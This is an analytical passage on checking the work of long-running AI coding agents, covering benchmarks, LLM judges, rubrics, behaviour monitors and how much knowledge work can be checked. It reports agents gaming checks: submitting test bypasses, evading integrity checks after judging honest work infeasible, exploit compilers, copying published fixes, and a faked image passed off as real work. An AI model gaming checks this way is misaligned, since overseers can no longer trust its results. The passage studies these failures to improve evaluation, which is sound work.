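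The four newer models all write less verbose code than the average agent in the original study, and GPT-6 Astra's is slightly less verbose than the human average. Only Fable 5.1 has lower erosion than GPT-5.5, and the difference is slight. GPT-6 Astra solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5, and the others solved the same number or fewer. This is surprising given how much newer models improved in BOBA-Bench. One possible reason is that some hidden tests check for behaviour that the specification leaves open, which even a better programmer couldn't guess.

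It is less clear that untidy code causes the failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bloat, its code's erosion fell from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%. But the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, when it should have risen if bad structure were the main obstacle. With these instructions, most models' code started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents did only about one point worse on their own code than on the developers' code. Both studies cover short histories, though, and the damage may take longer to appear.

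The software company HumanLayer had that experience, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*. Its founder, Dex Horthy, says that it let agents build a system with light supervision for three or four months. The company deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The system grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, including four processes that exchanged messages in several ways, and HumanLayer eventually abandoned all of it. Horthy attributes this to agents imitating the code they find, so that one poor decision becomes the model for the next.

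This is one company's account, with no human team for comparison, and HumanLayer sells tools that help engineers keep control of agents' work. Leaving bad code in place also made the test harsher than normal practice. Still, the test ran for months, unlike any benchmark here, and the imitation Horthy describes would do more damage the longer a project lasts.

### How often agents game the check

Gaming is easier to spot than poor structure because it leaves traces in the agent's log. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaming on 20 large tasks, such as writing a C compiler or building a working copy of Slack. They estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness made five attempts at each task, 1,300 in total, with time limits of two to ten hours. No combination solved more than 30%.

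A judging model helped examine each attempt's log, submitted work and test results, and gave the attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one step that looked like an effort to get around the check. In 10.2%, or 132 attempts, the submitted work contained a clear bypass, and none of these received credit.

The rate varies widely by model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7. These are all strong models, so the tendency to game a check seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. The study doesn't cover models from the second half of 2026, but the problem has persisted in other benchmarks. For example, Snorkel AI dropped five tasks from the Senior SWE-bench score after detecting consistent gaming.

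SWE-Marathon's defences work in layers:

1. Before releasing a task, the researchers tell an agent to look for ways to cheat. They found and fixed 12 weaknesses like this.
2. During the run, the final tests and reference answers stay out of the agent's reach. Six of the tasks also block internet access.
3. At scoring time, separate integrity checks look for signs of cheating, such as altered tests or tools. If one finds something, the score is zero however many tests the program passes.
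4. For some products with a user interface, an evaluator agent also operates the program in a browser. The final score is the lower of its verdict and the test result.

The browser stage catches honest mistakes too. One Slack clone passed all its server tests, but users couldn't get past the registration window.

None of the 132 bypasses the audit found succeeded, but others may have. The audit can find only bypasses that leave a trace or trigger an integrity check. One that got past both the tests and the judging model would have counted as an honest success, so Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

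### Why long runs make it worse

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, of which the tests can detect 80. The agent runs the tests, fixes the faults they detect and repeats. After a long run, it may have fixed all 80. The program is much better and passes every test, but the tests can no longer guide the agent because they can't detect any of the remaining faults.

The problem gets worse when a harness tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If each version has a 1 in 200 chance of exploiting a weakness in the tests, the chance that at least one does is 5% among ten versions and 39% among a hundred. In SpecBench, one search produced a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The harness then replaced it with an exploit that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

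Long tasks also make gaming the check more attractive. In SWE-Marathon, attempts to exploit the check used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. One agent, asked to rewrite Kubernetes, a large server-management system, decided after about 25 steps that an honest solution was infeasible and began trying to evade the check.

In an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents had to speed up 43 small pieces of code for graphics processors. The agents could measure the speed of each piece alone, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. After 10 steps, the agents had made the piece faster without speeding up training on 26% of tasks, and after 100 steps on 58%. The speed of a piece thus became a worse guide to what the researchers wanted as the agents took more steps. This doesn't prove that the agents turned to cheating, because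 more steps also produce more improvements of any kind, and a faster piece may make no difference if it takes up little of the total time.

### How much more checking helps

An owner can keep some tests hidden, add independent checks and monitor how the agent works, rather than rely on a single visible test suite.

If two checks each accept 10% of wrong work and their errors are unrelated, only 1% gets past both. If they accept the same wrong work, the figure stays at 10%. Adding a second check also means rejecting more correct work. Two checks that each reject 5% of it, again with unrelated errors, together reject nearly 10%. SWE-Marathon provides the best evidence that layered defences stop gaming, but Desai and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks with layers removed, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also tailored many of the defences to individual tasks. That effort is worthwhile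 for a benchmark that many models will take, but perhaps not for a company that needs one program.

Monitoring is more reliable when somebody other than the agent does it. When METR measures time horizons, it uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of gaming in the runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones. In the graphics experiment, Zhao and colleagues instead had agents review their own history for signs that they were exploiting the measure. With the best settings, this cut the share of misleading improvements from 79% to about 60%, but on a second set of tasks, one of the same settings raised the share from 44% to 65%.

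Held-out tests reliably expose an agent that has fitted its work to the visible tests, as they did with the fake compiler, but only while they stay hidden. If the harness sends work back whenever a held-out test fails, the agent gradually learns what that test checks, so the owner needs another hidden set for the final decision.

Hidden tests of a program's behaviour also can't catch problems that nobody wrote a test for. The agent in METR's first study never saw the tests, and all four solutions that passed them still needed work. SWE-bench also hides its tests from agents, and the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the work that passed. An owner can use another program to measure some of these problems, such as duplicated code, but a person or a model has to judge whether a design suits the project.

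## Checking work that has no pass-or-fail test

When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to judge whether a web page looks dull. A second language model usually does this instead, scoring the work against a rubric, a written list of qualities. Anthropic sells this arrangement as a feature called outcomes. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the user writes the rubric, and a separate grader compares the agent's output with it and points out what needs to change before the agent tries again. The grader has its own context window, so it doesn't see the agent's reasoning.

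### Putting the judgement in writing

Rubrics help people agree too. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared pairs of web pages built from the same request and either picked the better one or declared a tie. They agreed on 65% of pairs without a rubric and, in a different sample, on 92% with one. Excluding ties, agreement rose only from 91% to 96%, so the rubric mainly helped the experts agree on when two pages were equally good.

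The Korean edition of Anthropic's guide to the feature, *결과 정의하기*, recommends specific criteria, such as "the CSV file has a price column containing numbers", over vague ones, such as "the data looks good", because vague criteria produce erratic grades. Users who can't list their criteria can show Claude a good example, ask what makes it good and turn the answer into a rubric.

Anthropic's *Outcomes* argues that people could have written down beforehand most of the feedback they give on an agent's drafts. That seems plausible for the page's example, a research brief with citations. But according to the Qwen Team, some expectations become clear only when a result violates them.

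A rubric can also cover how the agent works. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested agents on two kinds of business task: turning 33 Figma designs into working web pages, and producing 183 chapters of course material. For the web pages, experienced engineers wrote a description of good working practice. The agents used it as instructions, and the judging models used a rubric based on it. One rubric item is whether the agent created a file of shared colours and fonts before it built the parts of the page, which a judge can check in the log.

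Three judging models from different companies scored the same 92 runs with two rubrics, one written by a model and one by engineers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.46 with the model's rubric and 0.60 with the engineers' rubric. The model's rubric had eight criteria and the engineers' had four, so the engineers' expertise may not explain the whole difference.

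### Four criteria for a web page

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a series of experiments with judging agents. Claude tended to build web pages that worked but looked predictable, and when it assessed its own pages it praised them confidently, even when a person could see they were mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore had one agent build the page and another judge it, and gave both the same four criteria:

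- Design quality: the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and default components. Purple gradients over white cards fail.
- Craft: the spacing, contrast, colour harmony and sizes of type are technically sound.
- Functionality: users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

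The first two criteria counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two. The weights therefore reflect the model's weaknesses rather than what matters most to a visitor, who would presumably prefer a bland page to a broken one. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores to bring its judgments closer to a person's. This made its scores drift less from one round to the next.

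In each round, the evaluator opened the page through Playwright, a tool that lets software control a browser. It explored the page, took screenshots, scored the design on the four criteria and wrote a critique. The builder then either refined the design or switched to a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds. In one run, for a fictional Dutch art museum, the builder had produced a polished dark page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it replaced that page with a three-dimensional room that had pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

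Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. A harness that keeps only the latest version would lose the better page in those cases. Including the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" in the criteria also had the side effect of making the pages look more alike.

Even the builder's first version, produced before any critique, was better than a page built without the criteria. Part of the improvement therefore came from telling the builder what mattered, which doesn't require a judge. Rajasekaran gives no scores showing how much the judge added.

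### A game maker and a music program

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planning agent that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner left out most technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. The resulting specification was too general to test directly, so before each stage the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on what "done" meant. The stage for a level editor had 27 criteria.

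The evaluator then used the running program as a person would, and also tested the server and the database. It graded the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the builder received a detailed list of faults.

Rajasekaran gave this harness and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the game characters didn't respond to the controls because the code connecting the characters to the game was broken. The harness's three agents planned 16 features in ten stages and produced a working game, although one wall was too high to jump over and their run cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's.

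The comparison used one run of each kind, and the larger harness had a planner, design instructions and separate stages as well as an evaluator. For the same money, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best result. In the logs, the evaluator found specific faults that the builder could act on, so it probably helped, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

The evaluator was also poor at first. It identified real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for decisions a person would have made differently and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Rajasekaran therefore supplied much of the human judgement before the unattended run began. The final evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that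 took many clicks to reach.

With Opus 4.6, the evaluator inspected the program only after the builder had finished, instead of after every stage. Rajasekaran asked this version to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator caught faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In its first report, it praised the design but noted that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

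The finished program had a working mixer and timeline, and its built-in assistant could put together a short song. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could check the controls but not whether the music was good.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could handle some builds alone that Opus 4.5 had needed an evaluator for, and on those builds the evaluator was an unnecessary expense.

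### What running a program reveals

The code for a record button can look complete, with a label, a function that responds to clicks and a change of colour, even if the button doesn't record anything. A judge that only reads the code has to trace the click through many files to predict whether it reaches the microphone, and that prediction can be wrong for the same reasons the builder's was. A judge that runs the program can click the button and look for a recording. Running the program also exposes faults that depend on several parts at once, such as a style rule that hides a button or an image that fails to load.

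Li and colleagues measured the difference with 502 test cases, each checking whether a web page could do a particular thing. Language models judged from the code, while UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate screens, used the page itself. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy figures.

| Judge | Accepted features that didn't work | Rejected features that worked | Right overall |
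|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 43% | 10% | 75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 19% | 30% | 75% |

The two judges were right equally often but made different mistakes. The one that used the page had less than half as many false passes as the other. It had more false alarms because it sometimes got lost on a working page and reported the feature as missing.

For a long run, false passes matter more. In the earlier example, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. By the same formula, a check with GPT-4.1's error rates would raise that chance to 60%. One with UI-TARS's rates would raise it to 76%, but would require about one and a half attempts per accepted step. The real gain would probably be smaller, because these test cases concern single features of web pages. Mistakes left in finished code are harder to find,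 and models that reviewed such code in BOBA-Bench did barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues also combined the two kinds of judge by accepting an interactive feature if either judge accepted it. Agreement with human experts rose by just over one percentage point. This rule removes false alarms but keeps every false pass that either judge makes. An owner who is away overnight would be safer requiring both judges to accept the work.

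Newer evaluators do better. *LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a tester that works through the browser without access to the code. On 70 web projects, its verdicts matched the majority vote of three people 85.7% of the time. Separate agents judged the code and how easily the project could be installed. When one agent did all three jobs in a single pass, it gave 21 projects no points and the other 49 full marks. A builder that received such scores couldn't tell whether its last change had helped.

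The Qwen Team used live interaction in training as one of four kinds of check it tried on its coding models. A model first lists all the clicks and entries needed to test a page. A program then performs them in a browser, and a judging model scores the recordings and the code against a rubric. Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting an agent decide after each click, and it keeps one mistake from leading to others.

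The team compared the live judge with judges that saw only fixed screenshots, or screenshots and code. Models trained with those judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. With the live judge, code length stayed stable and the models did better on test tasks. The team also used the live judge to choose the best of four attempts at each task and trained a model on those attempts. The model's score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84.

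### Why choosing is easier than accepting

The Qwen Team used an agent to inspect the finished code of whole projects built from a written specification. To test the agent, the team collected up to four versions of each of 104 projects and measured how often it picked the version that passed the most tests from the original project. With the first set of instructions, it did so 58% of the time.

The agent's failures resembled those of Rajasekaran's evaluator. It often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions without noticing that the whole project failed to start. Sometimes it repaired the builder's bugs before grading, or excused a failed test by deciding the builder's version was acceptable. Instructions against these habits raised its success rate to 67%. Adding more rules lowered it to 60%, apparently because the model couldn't follow them all. Claude Opus 4.7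 did best, at 70%.

Choosing the best of four versions is useful, but to end a run, a judge has to decide whether one version is good enough. The Qwen Team treated 8 out of 10 as a passing score. Projects that Opus 4.7 scored 8 or higher passed only 62% of the original tests on average, and those it scored 10 passed 72%. Some of the failed tests may have been stricter than the specification, but a harness that stopped at a score of 8 would still often deliver a project with serious gaps.

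A judge can be less reliable and still be useful for choosing training data. The Qwen Team trained a model only on projects that the judge had scored 8 or more, and the model scored 23.5 on a test of building whole projects, compared with 21.6 after training on the same number of randomly chosen projects. Training on all the projects, about twice as many, gave 24.8, so filtering got more out of a given amount of data but didn't produce the best model.

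Models also judge pages more accurately when they compare two directly than when they score each alone. In experiments by Li and colleagues, direct comparison raised agreement with experts by more than eight points on average. The best model reached 70% agreement, against about 85% for people. A harness like Rajasekaran's could save every version, compare them in pairs at the end, and deliver the best one instead of the last.

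Judging models can also look more reliable in published rankings than they are on a single piece of work. A judge applying the Qwen Team's web page rubric to code and screenshots ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but when comparing two individual pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Gupta and Chandwani found the same pattern. Their judging models and a human expert agreed on which of three agents was the weakest, but on individual runs their agreement was only 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for how the agent worked, on the scale where 0 means chance agreement.

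Errors that go in both directions cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but someone who commissions one program has only one result. Repeating the judgement helps a little. When Wang and colleagues took the majority of three evaluations, the typical variation in a project's score fell from 24 to 18 points out of 90.

### Fixed checks with a judge on top

A judging model has an easier job if ordinary tests have already checked whatever they can measure. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how the company checks the work of agents that make similar changes across thousands of pieces of software. The agent verifies its work with a single command whose workings are hidden from it. The command runs software that looks at the project's files, chooses the right tools, runs the formatting, build and test steps, and returns only the relevant error messages.

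Once these checks pass, a model compares the change with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, the model has rejected about a quarter of the changes, and agents have then corrected about half of those. It usually rejects a change because the agent did more than requested, such as restructuring code or switching off an unreliable test. The fixed checks can't catch this, since a test suite passes more easily with a test switched off.

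Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so we don't know how many of its rejections were correct. Some were probably false alarms. *QCon London 2026*, a brief summary of a conference talk, reports that Spotify found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes, and that the company relied more on instructions to the agent as models improved.

The Qwen Team combined tests with judging models in training. One model screened the training tasks for unclear instructions and for tests that didn't match the instructions. Removing the bad tasks improved the trained model on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

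Another system, the behaviour monitor, checked the agent's log for shortcuts such as downloading the published fix. Agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4% of attempts, but those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Training would have rewarded this shortcut if the monitor had not penalised it.

| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Without monitor | With monitor |
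|---|---|---|
| Passed using a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without a shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the monitor made the model worse. The paper's introduction attributes the improvement to the task screening and the monitor together, but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor.

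The fall to 0.56% may also exaggerate the success, because it counts only the shortcuts the monitor recognises. A model that had learned other shortcuts would produce the same figures. To reduce this risk, the team had a reviewing agent search recent logs for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list.

Checks are more useful when they explain what went wrong. In the Figma tasks, Gupta and Chandwani counted 590 errors during the agents' work, such as failed commands and builds, and the agents recovered from 70% of them. They fixed more than 85% of syntax, type and build errors, for which the tools give precise messages, but only one of six configuration errors. For two of the three agents, the harness automatically turned problems in the page preview into structured instructions. Codex did not have this feature and still recovered from a slightly higher share of its errors than the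 other two, so the precise messages from ordinary tools may have been enough. However, all these errors were visible when they occurred, unlike mistakes that no tool reports.

### Feedback from users

Users know best what they wanted, but they are absent during an unattended run. The Qwen Team therefore used users' reactions to earlier work. It collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company, and had a model label each of the engineers' messages as approval, complaint or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the messages were complaints and only 3.5% were approval, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next request. More than half of the complaints were about mistakes in carrying out the work, and about a fifth were about misunderstood requests.

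The team then trained a model to favour work like that which users had approved and avoid work like that which they had complained about. On a private benchmark, the model solved 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for a model trained on the same conversations without the labels, a gain of 13.3 points. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the gain was 5.6 points. The agent starts its next run with some knowledge of what people tend to reject, but nobody tells it during the run whether its work is right.

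### Does the judge share the builder's blind spots?

Rajasekaran's builder and evaluator were both Claude. If the builder misreads a request, a second copy may well misread it in the same way. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using programming problems with known answers. Each judge model had to predict whether a piece of code would pass a particular test. The researchers then compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed code with how often it wrongly passed failed code by unrelated models.

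Eight of the 12 judges were clearly more likely to pass their own failures than other models' failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%. Its ratio is large because it rarely passed other models' failures, and its errors fell disproportionately on its own code. This fits the objection, because a model that understood the problem well enough to see the fault would probably not have made it. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a clear bias.

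Using a judge from another company only partly helps. When Pombal and colleagues let five models from different families vote on the simple instructions, the bias shrank but did not disappear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work which found that judges also favour models that behave like themselves. Agreement among several judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In LH-Bench, judges from three companies agreed with one another far more than with the human expert, although the expert rated only the finished pages and the judges' agreement of 0.60 was on the agents' working practices.

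The objection applies much less to faults that show up when the program runs. Rajasekaran's evaluator could find from the running program that the record button recorded nothing, without understanding music software better than the builder. Excessive leniency was also partly correctable. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

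The agreement on what "done" means offers less protection than it seems to, because the builder proposed how to verify each stage and its misunderstandings could pass into the criteria. Philipp saw the same danger in agents that write their own tests. To catch such a mistake, the evaluator needs information that neither agent produced, such as a person's scored examples, an existing program to compare with, a complaint from a user or, for the music program, the judgment of someone who has listened to the song.

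## How much knowledge work has a checkable success criterion

The evaluator of the music program could confirm that the buttons worked but not that the songs were good. The fourth step of the argument from checks is that much knowledge work (work people do mainly with information, at a computer) similarly lacks a reliable check. How much lacks one depends on what we count and what we accept as a check.

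Suppose an accounting firm does ten kinds of task and software can check seven of them. If those seven take 12 hours of a 40-hour week, 70% of the kinds of task are checkable but only 30% of the hours. If junior staff do the seven at half the hourly pay for the other work, the checkable tasks account for about 18% of wages. And if every employee also does some of the other three kinds, no job at the firm is fully checkable.

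Hours are probably the best unit for judging how much work agents could do unsupervised. Most studies count tasks instead, because they rely on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. O*NET includes ratings of each task's importance and frequency, but not the hours it takes.

### From a data migration to a research question

A check may be an existing program, a program somebody could write, or an expert who reads the work. Most tasks have parts that suit each kind of check, as a rough sorting of six examples shows.

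| Task | A program can check now | A program could check after preparation | An expert has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data migration | Every record arrived and the totals match | Converted records follow the new system's rules | Which of two contradictory records to keep |
| Tax return | The sums are right and the forms complete | Entries match bank and payroll records | Whether an unusual expense is deductible |
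| Legal brief | The cited cases exist | The cited passages support the claims | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Sales plan | The figures add up | The forecast is in line with past sales | Whether customers will respond as planned |
| Design review | The review covers every required item | The design avoids a list of known faults | Whether the review missed a serious fault |
| Research question | The code runs and the results repeat | The experiments used enough data | Whether the results answer the question |

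If a program must be able to check the whole result today, only the data migration qualifies, and only while the old database is still available for comparison. If checks that somebody could build also count, the tax return probably qualifies too, at least for people with ordinary finances. If an expert's judgment counts, so do the brief, the design review and the research. An expert can find flaws in the sales plan, but only next year's sales will show whether it worked, and even then a competitor's price cut might explain the result. Depending on the definition, one, two or five of the six tasks are therefore checkable.

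A machine can't always check routine work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts work by how new it is and by how far a machine can check it. A standard report is routine, but a person still has to read it to check it, whereas a machine can check even a new algorithm if it comes with a test suite.

Cost matters too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines the share of work that people can verify as

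m_H = ∫₀¹ 1[c_H(i) < B] di

Here i runs over all tasks, c_H(i) is the cost of having an expert verify task i, and B is the most anyone would pay for that verification. The bracket equals 1 if verification is cheap enough and 0 if it isn't. A client might pay for an hour of a lawyer's time to check a merger contract but not a letter about a parking fine, even though the lawyer could judge both. The paper defines a separate share for tasks that agents can do for less than a worker's wage. The two shares can differ, since some tasks may be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The paper defines these shares but does not measure them.

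### The nearest published estimate

Most research on AI and jobs doesn't measure whether the success of a task can be checked. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of how far AI could automate or assist work and how much people use it. Checkability is not among the categories they list. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) comes closer by scoring each O*NET task for how much of it is doing and how much is judging. But a task that is mostly doing, such as writing a sales plan, can still have a result that is hard to check.

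*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest to estimating how much knowledge work has a checkable success criterion. It rates O*NET tasks by how easily developers could train AI on them. Starting with 17,951 tasks, a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, set aside the 44% that need a human body and scored each of the remaining 10,045 from 1 to 10 on eight criteria. One criterion is verification, where 1 means that only rare experts could judge the work and they would disagree, and 10 means that a program can check it with certainty.

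The average verification score was 5.2, the second lowest of the eight. A quarter of the tasks scored 3 or less, the median was 5, and at most a quarter scored above 7. If we call a task checkable when it scores 8 or more, at most 25% of computer-based tasks and 14% of all tasks are checkable. This cutoff is arbitrary, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink don't set one and their published instructions describe only the two ends of the scale.

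The scores have other weaknesses as a measure of checkability:

- The instructions told the model to consider methods that might exist within five years, including AI judges, so a task can score well without having a check today.
- No person verified the scores. Two other models ranked the tasks similarly, but one of them rated computer-based tasks noticeably higher overall (60 out of 100 on the combined index, compared with 52), and all three may share the same misconceptions.
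- Every task counts once, whether it takes ten minutes a month or most of the week.

Task lists may also leave out the parts of a job that are hardest to check. Cohere (2026), an AI company, says an older set of scores captures what people can itemise but not judgement.

The ranking of occupations is probably more reliable than any percentage. Payroll clerks, proofreaders and tax preparers score above 70 on the combined index. Writers, editors and physicists score low among occupations done almost entirely on computers. The same task can score differently in different jobs. "Prepare reports" scores high for a statistical assistant, who formats tables of numbers, and low for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh evidence and other people's views.

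Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also compared their index with a widely used measure of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. For computer-based tasks, the correlation between the index and people's ratings on that measure was −0.10, which is close to zero. So the occupations where people expected AI to save the most time were not the ones where it would be easiest to train. The index combines eight scores, so we can't attribute this to verification alone. But the finding fits the last step of the argument, that what models can do and what people can hand over to them may grow at different rates.

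No sound estimate of the checkable share seems to exist, so the rest of the evidence is indirect.

### Who grades benchmarks of professional work

Benchmark designers have a strong incentive to grade with a program, because it is cheap and gives the same answer every time. They usually turn to human graders only when a program can't grade the work well enough. Three benchmarks cover professional work outside programming. The table combines figures from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) with newer results for the Remote Labor Index.

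| Benchmark | Average human time | Who grades | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 74% as good or better (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index: freelance projects | 29 hours | People decide whether a client would accept it | 15.8% accepted (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents: banking, consulting, law | 2 hours | A model applies a rubric | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

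OpenAI built its *GDPval* benchmark from tasks that experienced professionals wrote (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). In one task, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment. Experts from the same occupation see the request and rank two or more unlabelled results. Each comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks, which would take one expert about a year of full-time work per model.

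Even then, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full replacement for them. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a model judge to rank newer models on GDPval's public tasks. As Brand and Burnham explain, that judge compares AI results only with one another, so its rankings don't show how often the work is as good as a professional's.

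A program could have at least partly checked some of these tasks, for example by verifying the sums in the price quote. OpenAI needed one method for 44 occupations, so its use of experts doesn't prove that every task required them. But it chose tasks with complete instructions and a finished product, and left out work that depends on conversations or unwritten knowledge. That work is presumably harder to check.

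Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects, such as product animations and floor plans, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. They first tried writing a detailed rubric for each project, but some results met every item and still fell below professional standards, particularly in design. They switched to asking evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

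Scale Labs, which runs these evaluations, reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence of how well people agree on borderline work, because nearly all the work was bad. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything.

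Success rates have since risen. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised their work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out, so these scores already include whatever help a judging model can give.

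The center also built an automated judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted older models' work at the same rate as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, nearly three times as many as people did, so at least 65% of the results it accepted must have been false passes. For Opus 4.8, at least 56% were. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the room didn't exist. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, as judging models often do.

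Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork from the Remote Labor Index. Some were hard to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. But they also excluded back-end programming, which a test suite can check fairly well, because it didn't suit their viewing software. The index therefore shows that checking is hard for much visual work, but not how common such work is.

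APEX-Agents shows that a model can grade some professional work. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a particular breach counts as personal data under European law, and the rubric lists facts that the answer should contain. But somebody had to work out those facts beforehand, and a law firm with a new case has no such list.

The Remote Labor Index also found that agents' success rates didn't fall as the human working time rose. This complicates the argument from checks, because agents should do worse on longer projects if they fail mainly by accumulating mistakes. The Center for AI Safety suggests that other factors matter more. For example, current models can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finish some digital art that would take a person hours. There were so few successes that a moderate effect of length might not show up. Still, the main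 limit for this kind of work may be missing skills rather than unnoticed mistakes.

### Where people use AI, and METR's messy tasks

If checks decided where AI is useful, people would use it most where checks are good. Anthropic reports that language models could theoretically perform 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude's use covers only 33%. In office and administrative work, the theoretical share is 90%. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a representative survey of US workers, likewise finds that theoretical scores explain only part of where people use AI.

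Usage data are a poor measure of checkability, because a person who asks Claude for help can judge each answer as it arrives. They are still informative about computing, which has the highest average score in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index and so presumably has some of the best checks available. Two thirds of the computing tasks that models could perform don't appear in Claude's usage, so something besides missing checks must be slowing adoption there, such as habit, cost or the use of competing products.

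METR says that most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks that an algorithm can score, and that they tend to involve dealing with other people. This is an informed opinion from people who design tests for AI, not a survey result. In METR's original time-horizon study, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which more closely resemble everyday work. In later research, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of relying on an algorithm.

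Even METR's messy tasks generally had an automatic check, so the lower success on them suggests that mess makes work harder for agents, not that agents lacked a way to tell correct work from incorrect. The second finding bears more on checks because it shows, as the maintainers' reviews of tested code did, that automatic scores miss faults that people notice.

The argument's fourth step therefore seems right if "check" means a program that exists today and covers the whole result. Probably only a minority of professional tasks have such a program, though no source supports a precise figure. The step is much weaker if an expert counts as a check, since experts graded every public GDPval task. They were slow and often disagreed, but an agent could finish a day's work and then wait for an expert's verdict.

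### Two unpublished research questions

Proof-checking software can settle whether a mathematical result is correct, but most other research depends on reviewers, who often disagree. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

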